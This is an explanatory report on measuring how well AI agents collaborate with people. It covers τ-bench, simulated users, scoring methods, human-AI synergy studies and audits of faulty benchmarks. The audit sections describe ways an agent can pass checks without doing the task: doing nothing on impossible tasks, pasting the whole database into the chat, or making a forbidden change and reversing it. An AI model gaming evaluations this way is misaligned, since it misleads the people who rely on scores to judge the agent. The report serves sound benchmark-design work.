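# Measuring how well AI agents collaborate with people, using real and simulated partners

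## What human-agent collaboration is and why it needs its own measures

An AI agent is a system that replies in text and also takes actions, such as calling software tools, editing files, querying databases and placing orders. Human-agent collaboration is work that an agent and a person do together over several exchanges. Evaluating that work differs from evaluating the agent. In the usual test, the agent receives all the information at the start, works undisturbed in a browser, code terminal or other software, and is scored on the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) described many existing benchmarks this way and proposed one that includes a customer.

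People stay involved because they have knowledge and responsibilities that the agent lacks. A traveller knows which departure times are bearable, a developer may remember why a colleague wrote a module in an odd way, and a manager has to answer for the report that goes out. Much of this isn't written down when the work begins. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark drawn from professional work, describes people who define requirements, produce intermediate drafts, revise decisions and move between agents and specialised tools. The exchanges can be long. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded sessions in which people and agents built things such as web apps and games. The median session had 7 user messages in the set of shorter projects and 26 in the set of longer ones.

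Developers surveyed in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) seem to hold fundamentally different views of what collaboration is. One respondent works closely with the agent when the code is unfamiliar or the requirements are vague. The agent summarises the code, and the developer checks the evidence and then refines the task into a plan to hand over. For this developer, collaboration is a phase that ends in delegation. An evaluation that treated every exchange as a failure of autonomy would misjudge an agent that collaborated well before the handover.

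An agent can carry out tasks well on its own and still collaborate poorly. Suppose a traveller wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than eleven in the morning. If the traveller says all of this in one message, the agent rules out the early departures and books an evening connection. If the traveller asks only for an economy seat to Seattle on the 20th, the same agent books the cheapest direct flight, which leaves at one in the morning. It searches and books without error both times, but the second time it fails to ask about departure times, so the traveller has to cancel. A different agent might make the opposite mistake and ask a dozen questions whose answers are already in the traveller's profile.

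The departure time in this example is hidden information, meaning a fact or preference that the user has and the agent must obtain through the interaction. Front-loading, or giving the agent everything at the start, removes the need to obtain it, which is the part of the task where both of these agents go wrong.

### What to measure, and with which partner

The joint result is what the agent and its partner produce together, such as a ticket, a document or a working program. User effort is the time, turns, corrections, reading and mental work the collaboration requires of the person. Satisfaction is the person's own judgment of the collaboration, including whether they would use the agent again. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. A traveller may get the right ticket after twenty tiresome messages, or enjoy the conversation and later find that the ticket is wrong.

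In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked people separate questions after each conversation with an agent: whether the task had succeeded, how efficient the agent was, whether it asked too few or too many questions, how much effort answering them took, and whether the person would use it again. One possible answer about success was that company policy ruled out the request and the agent clearly explained this. In customer service, a correct refusal is a good result, but a disappointed customer may well rate it lower.

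The partner in such a test can be a person or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed or trained to play the person the agent is serving. Only people can give direct evidence about effort and satisfaction, but recruiting them is expensive, and their sessions are hard to repeat because someone who has already done a task can't approach it fresh again. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 participants to cover 165 tasks three times each with a single agent. Comparing five agents in the same way would require a new set of conversations for each.

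A simulated user costs very little by comparison. Yao and colleagues paid 38 cents per retail task for the agent (GPT-4o) and 23 cents for the simulated customer (GPT-4), and both models have long been superseded. An evaluator can run the same task many times, or rerun it with one detail changed. But a bad agent doesn't waste a language model's time as it would a person's, so the model's ratings of effort and satisfaction are at best predictions about a person. Its behavior may also mislead evaluators, since simulated customers differ from real ones, as the title of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) suggests.

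### How τ-bench works

Much of the research on simulated users relies on τ-bench (Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark). The agent acts as a customer service representative in 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The New York–Seattle example above comes from one of the airline tasks.

Each task begins with a written instruction for the customer, which the agent never sees. Here the customer, Mia Li, wants a one-way economy ticket on 20 May, departing no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and if there are several options, she wants the cheapest. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. Under the instruction, she gives information only when the agent asks for it. A language model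 writes her messages from this instruction and the conversation so far.

The agent has a policy document and a set of tools. The airline agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database, which holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The customer cannot see the database directly, and the agent can read and change it only through the tools. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it, and it allows at most one travel certificate per reservation. The software enforces some of the policy's rules, but others appear only in the document, so an agent that overlooks them can break them.

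In the run that Yao and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o was the agent. It asked for the customer's user ID, then for the trip type, date, cabin, passengers and insurance. It searched for direct flights and offered two, leaving at 6 a.m. and 1 a.m. The customer said both were too early. The agent searched again and offered two evening connections through Atlanta, at $255 and $261. The customer chose the first and asked to pay with both certificates. The agent explained that only one was allowed and proposed using the $250 certificate and charging $5 to the card. The customer agreed, the agent made the booking, and the customer ended the conversation with a stop signal.

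At that point a program compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome the benchmark's designers recorded in advance: the right flights and cabin, three bags, and $250 and $5 from the right sources. Some tasks have a second condition. For instance, if the customer wanted to know an amount of money, the program also searches the agent's messages for that figure. The score is 1 if all of the task's conditions are met and 0 otherwise.

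This check works only if each task has a single correct ending, which is why the instruction is so detailed about certificates. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and reworded the instruction, repeating the process until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates. The resulting score is fast and objective, and it allows the wording of the conversation to vary.

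The booking passed, but the transcript shows problems that the score does not reflect. The agent never asked when the customer wanted to leave, and she had to correct it. It also never asked about luggage, but entered three bags, the free allowance for a gold member in economy, which happened to be the number she had. An agent that had asked both questions at the outset would also have scored 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that changes an order without the customer's explicit consent can score 1 too. The τ-bench score is therefore an incomplete measure of the joint result, and it does not account for effort or satisfaction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues note that later audits also found faults in some of the tasks and in the scoring.

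Yao and colleagues checked whether the simulated customer caused failures. They read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of prompting the customer model, and attributed no more than 4% of the failures to the customer. But reviewing only failures misses cases where the agent succeeded because the simulated customer made its job too easy.

Because runs are easy to repeat, it is also possible to measure what Yao and colleagues call pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. An agent with six successes in eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. In the original experiments,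 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A company that serves the same request thousands of times has reason to care more about pass^8 than about the single-attempt rate.

### Simulated users before language models

Programs were used to play the customer before τ-bench. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, trace the statistical version to 1997 work by Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini on spoken dialogue systems, the telephone services that book flights or give train times. Developers wanted these systems to learn by trial and error, but collections of real dialogues typically held around a thousand, far too few for that. The first simulated users chose each reply based only on the system's last utterance and how people had responded to it in recorded dialogues. Because such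 a user had no memory of earlier turns, it might say it was flying from New York and, one question later, that it was flying to New York. Later designs gave the simulated user a fixed goal to keep it consistent.

An experiment from the same Cambridge group showed that a poor simulated user can make an evaluation misleading. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking strategies on three simulated users. They awarded points for each detail the system obtained and confirmed, minus a penalty for dialogue length. The strategy trained on the simplest simulated user scored 129.9 when tested on that same user, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system. When tested on a more sophisticated simulated user, it scored 62.9. The standard practice at the time, testing on the training simulator,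 would have missed this drop.

### Fidelity, predictive validity and the order of agents

The 2006 survey distinguished two ways to evaluate a simulated user. Direct evaluation compares its behaviour with that of people, while indirect evaluation examines how it affects the system that interacts with it. The corresponding terms in this report are fidelity, which is how closely a simulated user behaves like the real users it stands for, and predictive validity, which is how well results with simulated users predict results with real people. The field was slow to agree on how to measure either. In *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, Pietquin and Hastie (2013) found no commonly adopted metric.

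Fidelity is only loosely linked to predictive validity and does not guarantee it. A simulated customer might write in stiff, over-polite paragraphs but hold back the same facts as a real one and object to the same mistakes, so its results could still predict the human ones well. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, a simulated user that sounds natural but approves broken work. When they compared six simulators, the one whose results best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

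Predictive validity takes two forms, ranking agents correctly and estimating their success rates accurately. Suppose that, working with people, agent A succeeds on 62% of tasks and agent B on 58%. One simulated user yields rates of 80% and 74%, which are far too high but still rank A first. Another yields 59% and 61%, each within three points of the true rate, but ranks B above A. The first simulator is more useful for choosing between A and B, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether A is reliable enough to handle refunds unsupervised.

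Researchers measure the two forms separately, using calibration error and ranking agreement. Calibration error is the average gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Without the grouping, a simulator that makes easy tasks easier and hard ones harder can seem accurate because the errors cancel out in the overall rate. Ranking agreement is how closely two evaluations agree on the order of the same agents, usually given as a rank correlation from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Measuring it requires human results for several agents, which are scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, for example, collected human conversations with only one agent, built on GPT-5.2. Researchers can use these conversations to measure how far a simulator's success rate for that agent is from the rate with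 people, but not to test whether the simulator would rank it correctly against another agent.

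## Choosing the comparison and scoring the joint result

An evaluator of human-agent collaboration must first decide what claim to test, because the claim determines which results to compare. To show that its agent helps bookkeepers, a firm needs results from bookkeepers with and without the agent. To decide whether bookkeepers should keep checking the agent's work, it also needs results from the agent alone. The same experiment can show that the agent helps bookkeepers and that they don't need to keep checking its work.

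*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where they do better than either one alone.

Suppose a bookkeeper and an agent each check the same 100 invoices for errors. The bookkeeper judges 70 correctly and the agent 80. Both are right on 55 invoices, only the bookkeeper on 15, only the agent on 25, and neither on 5. When they work together, the agent gives its verdict on each invoice and the bookkeeper decides. Where they agree, the bookkeeper keeps the shared verdict. On the 40 invoices where they disagree, the bookkeeper picks the right verdict half the time. The team gets 55 + 20 = 75 invoices right, which is five more than the bookkeeper alone (augmentation) but five fewer than the agent alone (no synergy). For synergy,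 the bookkeeper would have to settle more than 25 of the 40 disagreements correctly, since always deferring to the agent already gets 25.

To do better than the agent alone, the bookkeeper needs to know something about particular invoices, for instance that the agent misreads handwritten amounts. If the bookkeeper knows only that the agent is more accurate overall, the best strategy is to defer every time, which only equals the agent's 80. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a result showing that a rule for combining human and machine decisions cannot, in general, produce synergy if it considers only their overall accuracy.

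Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where nothing rules it out, a team that falls short of synergy is hard to justify on performance alone, because the firm could use either the person or the AI, whichever does better.

For some tasks neither comparison is possible. The traveller in the τ-bench example cannot change the airline's database, and the agent does not know when the traveller is willing to leave, so neither could make the booking alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) criticises the usual comparison of people with and without AI for leaving out such tasks. An evaluator can still compare two agents, or compare an agent's results in conversation with its results when it has all the information from the start. The gap between an agent's results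 in these two conditions estimates how much worse it does when it has to work through a customer. The 2025 successor to τ-bench includes runs in which the agent starts with all the information.

| Claim | Results to compare |
|---|---|
| People do the job better with this agent | People with the agent; people alone |
| The person and the agent should work together | The team; the person alone; the agent alone |
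| Agent A is a better partner than agent B | Similar people with A and with B, on the same tasks |
| The agent gets the information it needs from the user | The agent in conversation; the same agent with everything front-loaded |

### What experiments have found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It puts tasks as different as spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds on one scale by using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation.

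The teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The typical experiment therefore followed the same pattern as the invoice example.

In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, teams exceeded the better partner by 0.19, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48 because only 34 effect sizes were available. Teams therefore did better at creation than at decisions, but the data don't establish that they outperformed the better partner at creation.

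Who was stronger alone made an even larger difference. The team did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One of the experiments in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This explanation depends on the person making the final decision, as was the case in more than 95% of the systems they examined. If they are right, leaving final decisions to people will reduce accuracy more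 as agents become better than people at more tasks.

All of these experiments predate current agents, and many paired a person with a system that only gave a prediction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. The results were similar, with a g of 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Excluding 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that could test for synergy changed the second figure to −0.20, still significantly different from zero.

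Only 171 of the effect sizes, less than 9%, came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone. One limit of the new analysis is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the final inclusion decisions, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues want larger, independent audits. Another limit is that they included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest agents enter the analysis late.

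Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better on both measures. The 2024 collection had only three experiments with a division fixed in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer finding is based on more data, but it is one of many correlations the researchers tested, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

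AI explanations made no significant difference to the teams in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 one. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes earlier experiments and offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also learned whether their answers had been right, and with negative synergy when they did not. The pattern is tentative, but if it holds, a comparison based on a single session without feedback may underestimate what a regular user would achieve with the same agent.

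*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports significant synergy among 667 people solving reasoning problems. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 23, though both models are now old. These gains are relative to people working alone, so in the terms used here they are augmentation and don't contradict the meta-analyses.

Their study does bear on whether the participants did more than copy the AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each problem was and how able each person was. They found that the ability to solve problems alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that people who benefited more from the AI on problems it could solve also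 tended to benefit more on problems it could not (a correlation of 0.80). Copying would have helped only with the problems the AI could solve, so the participants evidently got something else from the exchange, though the study does not show that they outperformed the AI.

*ChatBench* (2025) allows both comparisons. It takes questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, and gives each one to the model alone and to a person who answers by chatting with the model. Because the questions are the same, the evaluator can see where the person's involvement changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one.

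### Ways to score a result

The same score has to apply to every group in a comparison, which rules out some otherwise attractive measures. For example, an evaluator cannot use customers' verdicts to test for synergy, because an agent working alone has no customer to ask.

τ-bench scores a conversation by final-state match: a program compares the database at the end with the correct outcome on file. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set three conditions for such a check. The answer key should include every state that counts as a success. The comparison should extend to records the agent had no reason to touch, so that it catches side effects. And the correct state should be complicated enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident or with a trivial change. The method suits bookings, refunds and account changes.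 Even then it ignores the route, so an agent could make a forbidden change, reverse it and still pass.

A final-state match also gives the same zero to an agent that completes four of a customer's five requests and to one that completes none. Weighted checkpoints give partial credit by assigning points to each condition of the task. For the New York–Seattle booking, an evaluator might give 50 points for the right flight, 30 for the right payment, 10 for the bags and 10 for leaving out the insurance. But equal totals can describe very different results. An agent that books the 1 a.m. departure and gets everything else right earns 50. So does an agent that books the right flight, charges the wrong card, leaves out the bags and adds insurance. The traveller can't use the first ticket but can probably correct the problems with the second. One remedy is to give no points unless the essential condition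 holds. It also helps to fix the weights before seeing any results, and to report the share of fully completed tasks next to the average.

Actions that change something probably deserve most of the weight. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench. Each additional wrong database-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since τ-bench judges the final database and only such steps can alter it. In a real service, these steps are also the hardest to undo.

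Reports, plans and designs have no single correct version, so an evaluator can score them with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the total cost" or "uses the latest quarter's figures". The people who mark each criterion shouldn't know whether a person, an agent or a team produced the work. If a model does the marking, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that it is accurate, consistent with itself, in agreement with people and hard to manipulate. They found that the model rater in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply when the right response was that no answer existed.

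Zhou and colleagues give a useful example of how to check a model rater, although they used theirs to screen participants' role-playing and survey answers rather than to score the agent. One of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 then rated the same ones, agreeing with the researcher on 43 (84%). GPT-5 accepted 36 conversations, including 2 that the researcher had failed, and rejected 15, including 6 that the researcher had passed. It therefore discarded more good conversations than it kept bad ones, which is tolerable for screening data but would understate an agent's success rate.

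The remaining option is to ask the user. Users can consider preferences that nobody wrote down, and only they can tell whether a technically correct result is useful to them. But their judgment depends on what they can see.

### Success on every attempt

For an agent with six successes in eight runs, the pass^k formula of Yao and colleagues gives about a 0.21 chance of four successes in a row. Raising the success rate to the fourth power overestimates this chance on average, and here it gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The overestimate arises because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it, and it is largest when the number of runs, n, is small. An evaluator cannot use the pass^k formula for k larger than n, so eight runs per task allow pass^8 at most, where a task counts only if every run succeeded.

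The older measure pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the agent above, pass@4 is 100%, because it failed only twice and any four runs must include a success. This measure makes sense when someone can easily test each attempt and keep the one that works, as with a short piece of code. It is less useful for tasks like booking flights, where a later success doesn't make up for the trouble that earlier wrong bookings caused the customer.

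Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second about 6%. The first agent's owner can have human staff handle the requests it always fails, whereas the second agent's owner can't predict which conversations will go wrong.

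An agent can get a low pass^k because its partner behaves differently from run to run. In the original τ-bench experiments, Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero for the agent and one for the simulated customer, so much of the variation between runs may have come from the customer. With real people, an evaluator can give the same task to several participants, once each. Zhou and colleagues collected three conversations per task, which would allow an evaluator to calculate pass^3, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded with all three participants.

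### When the program and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the participants recruited by Zhou and colleagues answered whether the agent had completed their task, and the τ-bench program scored the same conversation 0 for failure or 1 for success. The two verdicts were only weakly associated. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association, was 0.168 across the 495 pairs of verdicts. Participants were no more likely to report success when the program scored 1. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored 0 to be successes. Of those scored 1, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes, so at most 67% were full successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities in the survey were also nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

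The program gave a score of 1 to 81% of the conversations in which participants said policy had ruled out their request. Both verdicts may have been right, so some of the disagreement about conversations scored 1 may not be real.

The conversations scored 0 are harder to interpret. One possibility is that participants missed real errors. If an agent says that a refund will go to a credit card but enters a gift card, the customer leaves satisfied and finds out later. If it waives a fee that the policy requires, the customer may never object. The survey asked participants whether their own goal had been achieved, and a breach of company policy can help a customer achieve it. Participants could see more than most customers, since the interface also displayed traces of the agent's reasoning and tool use. But they would have had to read those traces closely to catch a wrong entry, and the panel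 beside the chat held only their task and the role-playing rules.

The program may also have been too strict. Its answer key accepts only one outcome per task, and a real person may not follow detailed instructions exactly. If someone forgets to ask for the cheapest flight and is happy with another, the booking fails the check even though the agent did what it was asked. GPT-5's screening should have removed the worst role-playing, but in the hand-labelled sample it let through 2 of 11 conversations that the researcher had failed. The answer key itself may be wrong.

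### Audits and corrections of τ-bench

Auditors have found many wrong answer keys, along with faults that make the benchmark too easy. Zhu and colleagues point out that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible by design, such as a request to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. This agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the roughly 35% that GPT-4o achieved in the original experiments. Its pass^8 score is also 38%, the same as on a single attempt, because it does nothing every time. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the agent has to mention a piece of text from the database, and an agent that pastes the whole database into the chat passes.

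An evaluator can expose the first problem by running an empty agent and reporting its score beside the others, or by separately reporting results on tasks that call for a refusal. A better test would also check that the agent told the customer why it was refusing. Other benchmarks have similar problems. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had scoring that could misjudge a result, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it.

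Errors in the other direction are common too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, with problems including incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26 tasks, and the leaderboard now bases its main results on them. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the group withdrew one set of agent results in December 2025 because the examples given to the agent included tasks from the test.

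Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built the original benchmark, included corrections to it in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. The corrections replace incorrect expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the scoring. They draw on an audit by Amazon and suggestions from outside users, including several from Anthropic. According to a wiki article on the original benchmark, 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks were corrected. The article reports that among the models the maintainers reran, single-attempt scores on the airline tasks rose by about 14 to 20 percentage points, while changes in retail scores ranged from a small drop to a gain of 5.5 points.

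Zhou and colleagues used the uncorrected version of the tasks, so these figures allow a rough estimate of how much the faulty tasks contributed to the disagreement between the program and the participants. The agent's success rate with people was 63.6%, which means the program gave a score of 0 to about 180 of the 495 conversations. Participants rated about 127 of those 180 as successful. A gain of 14 to 20 points on the 50 airline tasks equals 7 to 10 tasks, and a gain of 5.5 points on the retail tasks equals about 6 more. With three conversations per task, corrections of that size would change roughly 20 to 50 scores from 0 to 1. The estimate is crude because it uses gains that other models made with simulated customers and counts only net changes. It still suggests that faulty tasks explain a substantial minority of the 127 disagreements and that most have another cause, either errors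 the participants didn't notice or conversations that departed from the script.

An evaluator who finds such a gap in their own data can investigate it by examining a random sample of the disagreements. A reviewer with access to the instruction, policy, transcript and tool log reads each one and records its cause: a bad answer key, an error hidden from the user, a user who departed from the task, or a refusal that both sides understood. Until this is done, it is safer to report both success rates than to choose one. Hidden errors deserve the most attention because satisfied users will not report them.

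The corrections also make older scores hard to use. On the original airline tasks, the five agents that Princeton HAL ranks as most reliable scored between 49.6% and 58.8%, a spread smaller than the effect of fixing the tasks. Scores from the original version and τ³-bench can't be compared, so a report should name the version as well as the models that played the agent and the customer. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, already lists the 2025 version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best agents.

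Faulty tasks may distort agents' scores more than their ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.958). However, Terminal-Bench tasks do not involve a customer, and some of the faults in τ-bench favour agents that refuse or do nothing. Fixing those faults could well change the ranking of agents that differ in how readily they act.

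## Choosing a benchmark for collaborative agents

In τ-bench, the customer only talks, and the agent does all the work. In real collaboration, the person often works too. A writer may edit a draft while the agent is still looking for sources, or a phone customer may have to change a setting on their own handset because the agent can't reach it. Several newer benchmarks cover such situations, but they differ in what the agent has to find out, what its partner can do and what earns points. An evaluator has to choose one whose features match the claim they want to make about the agent.

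### What a collaboration benchmark needs

A benchmark needs to give the partner information that the agent lacks, since otherwise an agent that ignores its partner could do just as well. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), an agent and a person work on the same document, and simulated travellers have budgets and accommodation requirements that the agent can't see. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents at a computer's command line, splits each task's specification into about 16 pieces. The simulated user reveals a piece when the agent asks for it or plainly needs it. Every task also has a version in which the agent gets the whole specification at the start.

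Benchmarks differ in whether the partner can act or only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, adds a phone-support domain in which the customer operates the phone. In *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user can replace a spreadsheet that the agent has already analysed, and the agent has to notice and redo the affected work. The simulated developer in *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) only comments on the agent's code. People do act directly when they can. In Collaborative Gym's study with real users, 21% to 32% of the users' actions were made directly in the workspace, and the rest were messages or waiting.

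Most benchmarks make the agent and its partner take turns, whereas Collaborative Gym lets either act at any time. Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 for each task, use the same agent with and without enforced turns. In each task, 14 of the 20 preferred having no enforced turns. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.95 without enforced turns and 3.55 with them for travel planning, and 4.25 and 3.55 for data analysis. A preference of that size in one task could easily be chance, but it appeared in both.

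A benchmark should score the collaboration process as well as the result. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for human-agent systems, scores whether the agent's questions were necessary, whether it used the feedback it received, and whether it asked for permission at sensible moments. A language model usually assigns such scores, so it needs the same checks as any other model rater.

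| Benchmark | Tasks | Partner | Who can act | What it scores | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym (2024) | 312 simulated tasks: travel plans, literature reviews, data analysis | Simulated user or a person | Both, at any time | Delivery, quality, satisfaction, balance of initiative | 99 people worked with one agent; annotators rated the simulated user |
| τ²-bench (2025) | 279 in retail, airline and phone support | Simulated customer | Both in phone support, in turns; elsewhere the agent | Mainly the final state | Annotators looked for simulator errors in 200 conversations |
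| SWE-Together (June 2026) | 109 from recorded coding sessions | Simulated developer | The agent | Code quality, corrections needed | Annotators tried to tell simulated developers from real ones |
| HAS-Bench (July 2026) | 397 in six domains | Simulated people | Depends on the setting | Success, safety, rescued tasks, quality of the exchange | People reviewed a sample of the scenarios |
| RealCLI (October 2026) | 101 command-line tasks | Simulated user with a script | Mainly the agent | Final state, collaboration checklist, product of the two | Experts reviewed the tasks; a model audited the simulated user |
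| Cowork-Gym (October 2026) | 64,900 in office work, software and data | Simulated user | Both | Final files, parts of the process | Agents test-ran each task, including the user's planned interventions |

### Working in a shared document

In Collaborative Gym, the agent can use the tools for its task, send its partner a message, or wait for its partner. Either side can send several messages in a row. The workspace has shared and private parts. In travel planning, for example, both sides see the itinerary, but each has a separate search window. The software notifies both sides when the itinerary changes, but when search results arrive it notifies only whichever one searched. It also alerts everyone after a period of inactivity, which can restart a session if each side is waiting for the other.

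Across the three tasks, the person contributes preferences when planning a trip, knowledge of the field when writing the related-work section of a paper, and an understanding of the data when analysing a table. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the person. At each notification it chooses to answer a question, give feedback, act in the workspace, do nothing or end the task. Searches run on stored databases, so every agent gets the same material. In the real condition, people use a web application with live search tools.

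Shao and colleagues compared an autonomous agent, a collaborative one, and a collaborative one with an added planning step, in which the model first decides whether to act, send a message or wait. Only the agent with the planning step, running on GPT-4o, worked with real people. Ninety-nine participants completed 150 sessions, 50 per task. Afterwards, they compared each joint result with what an autonomous agent had produced from the initial request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. The 95% confidence interval for related work runs from 53% to 79%, so that preference may be slight.

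The design of these comparisons favours the team. The autonomous agent never learned what participants revealed during the session, so some of the team's advantage comes from having more information and would exist even if the agent collaborated poorly. Participants also judged work they had helped to make. Since nobody did the tasks without an agent, the study can't show synergy in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense, only that the team's work was preferable to the autonomous agent's.

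The sessions went less smoothly than the results suggest. Three of the researchers annotated the sessions by hand and found communication failures in 65% of them, such as the agent not telling the user what it was doing or that it had finished. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by repeating a question the user had already answered. Satisfaction averaged 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis but 3.06 for related work, where participants had firm views about how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step.

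Simulated sessions contained similar failures. Communication problems appeared in 80% of them, and the frequencies of error types had a rank correlation of 0.80 with those in real sessions. The simulation was less informative about how well the agent understood its tools and their limits. Failures of this kind appeared in 28% of real sessions but only 13% of simulated ones. The live tools in real sessions may have caused problems that the simulation's stored databases didn't.

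### Counting the work that never arrives

Collaborative Gym measures quality only for work that the team delivers, and in simulation it stops a session after 30 steps. In simulated travel planning, GPT-4o alone delivered 87.3% of its plans, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. The basic collaborative version scored higher, at 0.641, but delivered only 74.5%. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, the averages become:

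- alone: 0.873 × 0.591 ≈ 0.52
- with the simulated user: 0.745 × 0.641 ≈ 0.48

The advantage of collaboration has reversed. The plans delivered through collaboration were still higher in quality, but the difference was not statistically significant and may not reflect better planning. If the sessions that ran out of steps were mostly about difficult trips, leaving them out raised the average quality without improving any plan.

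The reversal doesn't hold for every model. With the planning step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.64 by this calculation, compared with 0.57 alone. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.60 either way, and GPT-4o rises only to 0.49, still below its result alone. These are all 2024 models, so the figures illustrate how to count but are weak evidence about current agents.

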